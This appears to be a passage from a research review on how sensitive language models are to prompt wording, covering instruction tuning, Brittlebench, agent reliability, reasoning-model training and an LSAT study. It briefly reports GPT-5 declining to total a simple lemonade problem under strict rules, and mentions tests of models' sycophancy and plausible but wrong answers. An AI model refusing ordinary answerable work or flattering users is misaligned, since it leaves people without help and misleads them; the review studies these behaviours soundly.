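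The drop varied widely across tasks. On MMLU, new instructions made little difference, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.2. When the task was to sort a text into one of several categories, the two Alpaca models lost 14 and 16 points. Results also varied more across new instructions than across familiar ones. On BIG-bench Lite's question-answering tasks, the standard deviation of Flan-T5 11B's accuracy was 1.8 points across familiar instructions and 8.5 across new ones.

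Sun and colleagues think MMLU was easier because there are a limited number of ways to ask for one of four options, so the students' instructions resembled those in the training data. In Flan-T5 11B, the internal states after new instructions were closer to those after the nearest familiar instructions on MMLU than on any type of BIG-bench Lite task, which supports this explanation. But across individual instructions, this distance was only weakly linked to the loss of accuracy (*p* = 0.08).

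In another experiment, Flan-T5 11B did better on average across seven datasets with familiar instructions for the wrong task than with correct instructions it had not seen, provided that the wrong task called for the same form of answer. This is hard to explain if the model relied mainly on the meaning of the instructions. Invalid answers do not explain it either, because the scoring always used the permitted option that the model rated most probable. The gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink from the 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to the 11-billion-parameter one.

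Sun and colleagues did not test the base versions of these models, so a tuned model may still have been steadier than its base version on new instructions. The two sets of instructions differed in scope as well as familiarity, since the familiar ones were general ("pick one category for the following text") and the students wrote the new ones for particular BIG-bench Lite tasks.

Training the model to give matching outputs for paraphrased instructions narrowed the gap. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase about a thousand instructions, then added a training penalty for any difference between the model's output probabilities under an instruction and under its paraphrase. They kept the model's own parameters fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of numerical vectors placed before the text. On BIG-bench Lite, this cut the gap from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca 7B and from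 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5 3B, almost entirely by raising accuracy on the new instructions.

The soft prompt barely helped without the penalty. Ordinary tuning of the whole model on the paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5 3B on MMLU by 7 to 9 points, on both familiar and new instructions. Adding phrasings did not by itself make the model steadier, but a thousand paraphrases is a small training set, so this doesn't show that more phrasings are useless.

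### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that tuning makes models less sensitive to prompt wording, although their paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, is the best-known study to question whether tuning makes models more dependable. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Nine of the tuned LLaMA and BLOOM models had an exactly matching base version, which helps separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

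Zhou and colleagues tested models on five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions and transforming information, for example by reordering a list. Each had 15 phrasings that a person might naturally use. They marked every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, counting refusals and text that doesn't answer the question as avoidant. They used features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram to estimate how hard each question is for people, and calibrated the estimates against a survey of human expectations.

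The tuned models were more stable across phrasings than the base models, both in whether they answered correctly and in whether they avoided giving a wrong answer. The most powerful tuned model in each family was among the most stable. But Zhou and colleagues still found some variability at every level of difficulty, so a user could not avoid it by sticking to easy questions. In one of their examples, a model fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =".

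The title's "less reliable" refers mainly to other results. Tuned models avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers, which human checkers often missed. They also still made mistakes on questions that people find easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level on any of the five tasks, after correcting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easiest science questions.

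Public accounts of the study have tended to oversimplify these results. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, quotes Schellaert as saying that models are becoming increasingly unreliable "from a human point of view", but the paper's results on prompt wording suggest the opposite. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, shared the paper's concern about models that answer when they should not, and summarised it as finding that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. The evidence shows that errors on easy questions persisted as models improved elsewhere, rather than that they became more common.

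The models in the paper were already old when it appeared, but in a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of examples in which newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed on easy questions or changed their answers when the wording changed. The examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the failures still occurred in 2024 but not how often. Most of the models ran in ordinary chat interfaces, so some apparent effects of wording could be run-to-run variation.

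### What training on many phrasings leaves unsolved

More recently, Sadrieh (2026) tuned four base models for *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. Two were from the Llama family and two from Qwen3, and they had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with tasks that were not in the training data. Some versions of each model were trained with one template per dataset and others with several, all written by people.

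Training on a mix of many templates instead of one raised every model's average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points. On the two small models, the variance in a question's score across templates fell as the number of training templates grew, but across all four models, Sadrieh found no reliable reduction.

A large gap remained between the best and worst templates under every training method. It equalled 34% of the average score for Llama-3.1-8B and 57% for Llama-3.2-1B. The score measures how closely the generated text matches a reference answer, so part of the gap may reflect the form of the answer. The gap narrowed for every model when Sadrieh had the models rank a fixed set of options instead of generating text.

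The advantage of training on many templates rather than one was also larger on new questions from the training tasks, which used familiar templates, than on unseen tasks. Sadrieh concludes that much of the advantage comes from having covered the templates in training. The unseen tests changed both the task and the templates, so they can't show how much each change reduced the advantage.

Choosing a better template would not remove the remaining sensitivity, because the best template differs from question to question. Sadrieh measures this by comparing two gaps:

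interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template overall) ÷ (average gap between the best and worst template for each question)

The fraction is 0% if the same templates are best and worst for every question. It is 100% if all templates have equal average scores but the model answers individual questions correctly under some and incorrectly under others. It averaged 54% across the models and datasets, so a comparison of average scores would miss more than half of the variation in answers to individual questions.

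Sadrieh also looked at why training on many phrasings doesn't simply teach a model to ignore them. For each template, the training software computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter to improve the answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging shrank the gradients by about a fifth. With five templates and random directions, about 94% of parameters would have some disagreement, so the gradients mostly agreed. The remaining conflict still seems to matter, because discarding the disagreeing adjustments roughly halved the per-question variance on the two small models. It gave no such advantage on the two 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters.

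The models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and they did not go through the reinforcement learning that developers now usually add after instruction tuning.

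## Have newer generations of models become less sensitive?

Newer models are usually less sensitive than older ones to a prompt's layout and to irrelevant additions. But garbled text, such as typos and stray spaces, reduced the accuracy of strong models from 2025 about as much as that of much weaker ones. In a September 2026 test, the newest models handled loosely explained tasks far better than slightly older ones did, but they still often failed when a task wasn't explained at all.

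Users can learn from such comparisons what to expect from a newer model, but not what caused a difference. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and training methods all at once, and commercial developers disclose little about any of them. A newer model may also be more consistent simply because it gets more questions right, or because the test questions were in its training data and it recalls the answers whatever the wording. The results also depend on how the researchers set up each model, including how much reasoning they allow before it answers.

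### Typos, padding and paraphrases

For Brittlebench, which appeared in March 2026 and in a revised version that October, Romanou and colleagues applied 15 edits to the prompts of eight benchmarks. The edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos, delete common words, merge or split words, or insert stray spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
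- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing, which GPT-4o carried out, changes the vocabulary or the sentence structure, or rewrites the question freely.

The default word-level edits are heavy. Each word has a one-in-two chance of a typo, and each character has a one-in-ten chance of being followed by up to ten added spaces. Few people type this badly, so the losses overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors. But almost all the questions were still answerable, except for a few where the edits damaged something essential, such as the phrase "greater than".

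Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table shows average accuracy on these six with unaltered prompts, followed by the points lost to the most damaging edit in each group. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Unaltered | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrasing |
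|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

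Each of the eight models lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points to its worst word-level edit. That edit was typos for six of them and stray spaces for Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. Claude lost the least, but the estimates are imprecise because they come from only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for its loss runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points, and the interval for Llama-3.1-8B runs from 5.0 to 17.2.

Padding separated the models much more clearly. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points, while the open models lost between 5 and 22, usually because of quotation marks. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-8B lost more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B. Layout can still affect commercial models, as the accuracy of the GPT-5.2 models on visual questions varied by about 4 points between formats.

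The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models give the cleanest comparison between generations because they are the same size. Padding and added context lowered Llama-3.3's score less than Llama-3.1's, but word-level edits lowered it slightly more. The difference between the models was larger when the prompts included worked examples. Adding a persona then lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 14.7 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 0.5, while quotation marks lowered them by 16.2 and 4.2 points. The newer model's training seems to have made it better at ignoring irrelevant text around a question, but not at reading a question whose words have been altered.

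Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it raised the accuracy of both Llama-3.1 models by 2 to 3 points. This may not show that models handle human rewording well. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to read than the original questions because they use more standard language.

#### GPT-5's unusual results

Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models are about as sensitive to prompts as smaller open ones. Their results for word-level edits support this. When the prompts were paraphrased or given added context, however, the evidence comes largely from GPT-5, as Claude's performance dropped very little.

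GPT-5's results are a poor guide to how it behaves in normal use. It ran with minimal reasoning, and its 74.0% on unaltered prompts was below the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Leaving aside padding, ten of the other twelve edits lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, whether they put spaces around punctuation or rewrote the whole question. Those spaces lowered most of the other models' scores by 0.3 points or less. Such similar losses from such different edits suggest a common cause, perhaps in how the software ran or scored the altered prompts, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

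#### Programming and arithmetic

The other two benchmarks are HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Romanou and colleagues tested only Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on them.

Word-level edits cut programming scores from 37% to 1% for Qwen and from 48% to 2% for Llama. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, writing code like "return numbe r", which can't run. The logic was often still sound, so the models failed more at repairing the text than at understanding the task.

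On the arithmetic problems, padding cut Qwen's score from 65% to 20% and Llama's only from 54% to 49%. Added context raised Llama's score to 66%. Both models' scores on the unaltered problems look low for grade-school arithmetic, so the software may have missed some correct answers.

Combining edits usually lowered scores further. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell by up to about 45 points, and the same two edits could have quite different effects depending on their order.

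### How often individual answers change

To capture flips that cancel out in the averages, Romanou and colleagues calculate the brittleness share. If a model answers a question correctly under a fraction *p* of the prompts, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*). The share is the average of this over all questions, divided by the total variance:

brittleness share = average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ( *a*(1 − *a*) ), where *a* is the model's overall accuracy.

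(For results on several benchmarks, they add up the variances before dividing.) The five-question table near the start of this report gives an example. The model answers three of the questions correctly under two of the three prompts, so each of those has a variance of 2/9, and the other two have none. The average across the five questions is 2/15, or about 0.13. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing the average by the total gives a brittleness share of 56%.

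The share was roughly half for most of the open models, large and small, and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts disagree on a question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p* across prompts, its flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average flip rate is twice the variance within questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, a share of one half means a flip rate of about 16%, and a share of one quarter means about 8%.

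This looks like a real advantage for the commercial models, though its size is uncertain. The share includes run-to-run variation, and a harsher set of edits would raise it for every model. Because it is a fraction, it can also stay high when a model makes very few errors. The share was over half on MMLU and GPQA but lower on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to prompts.

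How much the models' ranking changed also depended on the edit. Romanou and colleagues compared the order of the six open models before and after each edit using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same. Swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos (about three such swaps) and 0.63 for line breaks. With worked examples, it was at least 0.92 for most edits. Some of these models had similar scores before the edits, so small changes in score, including chance variation from single runs, could easily have reordered them.

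### A small benefit from written-out reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might explain some of the gains between generations. Romanou and colleagues tested this by prompting Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). They edited the test prompts with typos, deleted words and stray spaces, the three word-level edits that had hurt performance the most.

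Written-out reasoning raised accuracy. Across 83,870 questions, it corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 right ones wrong. But it only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to the edits, from 2.79 points (92.00% to 89.21%) to 2.38 points (93.02% to 90.64%). That reduction is statistically significant, but the edits increased the number of errors by about a third with or without written-out reasoning.

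The same three edits lowered Claude's score by 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main experiment. One likely reason for the gap is that the reasoning test excluded questions where the software couldn't find an answer in the reply. Some of the losses in the main table may therefore come from replies the software failed to read, rather than from wrong answers. The reasoning test also averaged over individual questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight.

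Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the quality of the reasoning. The edits lowered the rating by two to three points out of 100, and better-rated reasoning more often led to correct answers. The researchers infer that reasoning protects a model only if the edits haven't damaged the reasoning. That is plausible, but GPT-5 was given the correct answer, so it may have rated reasoning lower because its answer was wrong.

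All of this evidence comes from one model that reasons when prompted to, so we can infer little from it about how reinforcement learning on reasoning affects prompt sensitivity.

### Instructions that help one generation and not the next

The elaborate prompts that users learned to write for earlier models may become unnecessary or even harmful as models improve. Khan (2025) reports such a case in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. Khan gave three OpenAI models grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K under three prompts. The first contained only the problem, and the second added an instruction to think step by step. The third and most elaborate told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and set rules, including a ban on outside common sense.

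| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

The rules gave the best results on the two older models, but on GPT-5 they did no better than the bare problem and worse than the simple instruction. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and argues that the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read ordinary language too literally. In one of his examples, a stall sells lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the rules, GPT-5 declined to give a total, on the grounds that "the same price" might mean the same total takings.

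Khan's results show that this set of rules was a poor choice for GPT-5, but they are only weak evidence that it was a good choice for GPT-4o. On GPT-5, the simple instruction got 31 more problems right than the rules did, which is too many to be chance, however much the two sets of errors overlap. On GPT-4o, the rules got four more right out of 100. Even if they corrected four wrong answers and introduced no new errors, a result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

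There is also some doubt about which model Khan tested, because the version name he gives for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model.

The spread across the three prompts, which is the more relevant result for prompt sensitivity, shrank from 7 points on GPT-4o-mini and 9 on GPT-4o to about 2 on GPT-5. Part of this must be a ceiling effect, since GPT-5 had at most six points left to gain. The rules also change what the model is asked to do, so a model that follows them closely should sometimes answer differently. GPT-5's worse results with the rules could therefore come from following instructions more closely as much as from brittleness.

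### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

It may be harder to get stable results from tests of whether models behave well than from tests with correct answers. In mid-2026, participants in a five-day project tested 14 models of widely varying capability for dishonesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used a language model to write 26 variations of each prompt, with changes ranging from formatting to tone, and had other models judge the replies.

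More capable models were not clearly more consistent, with one exception. Hypothetical framing made replies more sycophantic, but the increase was smaller in more capable models. That trend came largely from a few weak Llama models, and it is one result selected from many combinations of test and variation. Framing a request as hypothetical may also change what a good reply would be.

The project was too small to rule out a trend. It used two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so any result might be peculiar to those prompts. Many models also scored near the top or bottom of the scale, which left little room for their scores to change. One strength over Brittlebench is that the project repeated its prompts, running each original 20 times and each variation four times. On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between variations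 than between repeats of the original prompt, so wording did affect the scores on that test.

### Agents that succeed more often without becoming much more reliable

Unreliable behaviour can do more harm in an agent, a system that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks such as editing files or handling a customer's booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the agents' overall reliability score improved only slightly. Models from different leading developers had similar reliability, which suggests the problem is industry-wide.

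The reliability score combines several properties, including consistency of outcome across repeated runs and robustness to changes in the prompt. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, find the fraction of runs that succeed, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. To measure robustness, they divide the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1.

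Rabanser and colleagues intend these measures to be independent of accuracy, but the consistency score can fall as agents improve. If an older agent never completes a task and a newer one completes it half the time, the older agent scores 1 on that task and the newer one scores 0, even though the newer one is more useful. The same effect worsened GPT-4o's sensitivity score on programming problems in Zhuo and colleagues' tests. Consistency may have improved slowly partly because agents are beginning to succeed at harder tasks.

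The small gain in overall reliability is also weak evidence about sensitivity to prompts. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). Robustness to prompt changes makes up a third of the robustness score, which also covers faults in the agent's tools and changes in its environment, so it is a ninth of the total. Consistency of outcomes is another ninth, because the consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness to paraphrasing could therefore have improved a good deal without changing the total much. Rabanser and colleagues name consistency and predictability, not robustness, as the areas most in need of research.

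### Vague requests to the models of autumn 2026

The most recent evidence comes from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), in which models wrote programs to predict risk from past records. In one setting, a child-protection hotline must decide which calls to investigate, and the records show which children were reported again within six months. Families that were investigated also received help, which may have prevented further reports. The obvious approach, training on all the records, will therefore underestimate the danger to children who need that help. The usual remedy is to train only on cases that were not investigated, so that the program predicts what happens without intervention. Zhang and Coston also set equivalent tasks in healthcare and employment.

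They wrote seven versions of each request, with different amounts of guidance, and sent each version to each model 30 times. They tested the older models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) in August 2026 and the newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) in late September. The table shows how often the programs predicted the right thing in child protection, employment and healthcare, in that order.

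| Guidance in the request | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 20%, 0% | 23%, 78%, 2% |
| Context only | 51%, 51%, 57% | 100%, 99%, 99% |
| Context, with the aim stated briefly | 56%, 79%, 67% | 99%, 100%, 99% |
| Context, with the aim defined | 68%, 78%, 72% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Aim and assumption in formal notation | 93%, 99%, 96% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Procedure | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
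| Aim, assumption and procedure | 99%, 99%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The three requests with context come closest to being rewordings of each other. All of them explain how the predictions will be used and mention that an investigation may itself protect a child. They differ mainly in one sentence, which refers to "high risk cases" in one version and to "cases at high risk under screen out" (without an investigation) in another. This small difference affected the older models, whose success rate in the employment setting was 51% with the vaguest version and 79% with the slightly clearer one. The newer models succeeded at least 99% of the time with all three.

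This is a large improvement, but the versions don't mean exactly the same thing, so it shows that newer models need less explanation but is less direct evidence that they ignore wording. The newer models' scores also had almost no room to vary. The two sets of models differ in more than age, since the older one includes two small, cheap models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Without any guidance, most of the newer models' programs for child protection and healthcare still predicted the wrong thing. Removing the context lowered their success rate by 77 percentage points in child protection and 97 in healthcare. The missing text contained useful information, and the bare request literally asked for a prediction of the recorded outcome, so this drop isn't strictly sensitivity to wording. The models often recognised the problem anyway. In 57% of their replies about child protection, they acknowledged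 in the explanation that past decisions had affected the records but wrote a program that didn't account for it. In most of those replies, they warned the user about this limitation. Zhang and Coston used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the programs without running them. Its verdicts on the newer models' programs matched an author's in 104 of 105 cases.

The bare request also produced different results when Zhang and Coston repeated it. In the child protection setting, Opus 5.5 wrote a suitable program in 24 of 30 attempts and Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, but both succeeded every time in the employment setting. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training covered the employment data, which researchers have studied widely for this problem.

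## Are reasoning models less affected by how a question is put?

Strong reasoning models score nearly the same on multiple-choice exam questions regardless of the accompanying instructions or the order of the options. Typing errors in the question still lower their accuracy, and there is little evidence that reasoning reduces this effect. It is hard to tell how much of the models' consistency comes from reasoning, because few studies have compared several prompts on the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

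### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of how to train such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training starts from a base model and a stock of questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a definite answer or programming tasks with tests. For each question, it goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 replies, each containing some reasoning followed by an answer.
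2. A program rewards each reply for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. It does not judge the reasoning.
3. The software compares each reply's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the better replies become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in step 3 gives each reply a number called its advantage. If reply *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, then

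*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 replies are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the reward for layout). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 replies are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

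Step 4 maximises the average, over the group, of

min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*ᵢ ) − *β* · *D*.

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the reply's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability before the adjustment. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, which removes the incentive to change a reply's probability a lot in one step. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version of itself, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

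DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions in each. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek also trained its main model, DeepSeek-R1, on examples of readable reasoning and on ordinary requests. The last round of reinforcement learning for that model partly rewarded replies that people would prefer.

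All the replies in a group answer the same prompt. Training therefore pushes the model to answer that prompt correctly every time, but the reward doesn't compare its answers to two wordings of the same question. R1-Zero's training questions all used a single template. If reasoning models are more consistent across prompts, that is a side effect of how they reason or of how often they are right.

#### Two opposite predictions

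Reasoning could make a model less sensitive to wording by letting it restate the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning follows a consistent structure, in which the model first works out the goal of the problem and then breaks the problem into parts. If two wordings lead to the same statement of the goal, the wording should make little difference to the reasoning and answer that follow.

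If a reasoning model misreads the question at the start, every later step may build on the mistake. Rechecking helps only if the model rereads the question, and even then it may make the same mistake again.

Each prediction could be right for a different kind of prompt change. Restating should work well when the new prompt is as clear as the old one, as with a different instruction or order of options, but less well when the change hides or alters information the model needs.

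### Worked examples in the prompt

DeepSeek found in its own tests that R1 was "sensitive to prompts". Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the question, consistently lowered its performance. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, without examples.

Worked examples made base models less sensitive to templates, probably by showing them what kind of text should come next. Reasoning models don't need to be shown that. R1-Zero's training template also contained no worked examples, so examples may be unfamiliar and distracting to models trained this way.

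DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 still did worse when the prompt included examples. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets reasoning problems in absurd versions of the real world, the updated model got every problem right without examples and between 88% and 98% right with them, depending on the rules of the world. Examples lowered accuracy for nearly all the models tested, including non-reasoning models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, which dropped from 89% to 67% under one set of rules.

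Results for newer models are mixed. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models from the Gemma 4, Phi-4 and Qwen3 families with three prompts: the question alone, a request to reason step by step, and that request with worked examples. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest overall score, 77.6%, with the question alone. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 75.8% with worked examples. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the larger Gemma model scored highest with worked examples, so the best prompt depended on the task as well as the model.

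These results are stronger evidence about models trained to reason than about the effect of long reasoning itself. On TruthfulQA, Manik and Wang limited replies to 256 tokens and told the models to give only the answer, which left little room to reason.

One result in *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, goes against DeepSeek's warning. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 scored above 99% on two of the benchmark's tasks with four worked examples in the prompt. On the same benchmark, reasoning can lower a model's score on a task it already does well. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9% with reasoning on and 89.9% with it off. *SyntaxBench* attributes the drop to reasoning, which made the form of the answers vary more. Turning reasoning on made little difference for Gemma4-31B.

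DeepSeek's advice was sound for R1, but these results don't support it as a general rule for 2026 reasoning models. Examples are worth testing on the particular model and task.

### Instructions around the question

The best evidence that reasoning models are steady comes from a law school entrance exam. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past papers of the LSAT, an American test of logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Each question has five options. Ku used three prompts:

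- The first asked for the answer and gave no other instructions.
- The second told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score, and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options.
- The third told the model to reply with a single letter and nothing else.

With the first prompt, Ku also shuffled the options. The last column of the table gives the resulting flip rate.

| Model | Question only | Role and method | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed | Flip rate, options shuffled |
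|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 | 6.2% |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 | 29.7% |
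| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 | 25.0% |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three prompts. Because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, Ku also ran equivalence tests, which a model passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than two percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all of them. Within question types, only Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a significant difference, doing slightly worse on logical reasoning with the role and method (*p* = 0.009). With eight models and two types of question, one such result could easily be due to chance.

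The last two models are small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its written reasoning. They passed none of the equivalence tests, but this doesn't show that the instructions affected them. If the 7B model's answers flipped between prompts about as often as they did when the options were shuffled, the standard error of a difference in accuracy would be about 1.7 points. Even identical scores would then not have ruled out a two-point difference.

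#### How far the LSAT result goes

Ku varied the instructions but not the wording of the questions, so the study did not test the effect of paraphrases or typing errors. The five most accurate models also scored above 96% on every prompt, which left little room for their scores to vary.

All ten exam papers were older than the models, so the models may have seen the questions and answers in training. A model that had memorised an answer could give it regardless of the instructions. Ku checked for this with 77 questions from an exam released after the models' training data ended, and most of the models did about as well on these as on the older questions. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the new questions with all three prompts. But a model that can solve nearly every question would gain little from memorised answers, so similar scores on old and new questions don't rule out memorisation.

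The study also can't show that reasoning made the models steady across prompts. Ku turned reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy to 95.5% and 95.4%, but did not compare prompts again in that mode, so the models might have been just as steady without reasoning.

#### Instructions to reason

Reasoning training probably makes models less sensitive to at least one kind of instruction, which is whether to reason before answering. Whether an ordinary model writes out its reasoning can depend on the prompt, and this can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about typing errors, GPT-4o solved 42% of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 90% when it asked the model to reason first. A reasoning model reasons in both cases. Ku's third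 prompt restricted the reply to one letter but let the models reason first, so there was little reason for accuracy to fall.

For the same reason, asking a reasoning model to think harder achieves little. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested several prompts that asked for more thorough reasoning. Even the best made reasoning only 10 to 15% longer on average, with the same or slightly better accuracy.

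Other text in the prompt had a much larger effect on reasoning length. When a problem came with a long additional input, gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, cut its reasoning from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900. The reduction was still 51% when the model was asked for maximum effort. A reasoning model may ignore most variation in its instructions and still treat the same problem differently because of the surrounding text.

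*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether rewording the rules set for a model's reasoning changes how well the model follows them. Three reasoning models followed the rules about as well with the original prompt as with one that explained more concretely which part of the output the rules applied to. The paper concludes that such models are largely insensitive to wording as long as the meaning stays the same. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one alternative prompt, especially as the paper's main finding is that reasoning models often break these rules.

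### The order of the options

Shuffling the LSAT answer options changed each model's accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Individual answers were also stable in the strongest models. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong answers on 5 of 1,037 questions, while the distilled 7B model did so on 308.

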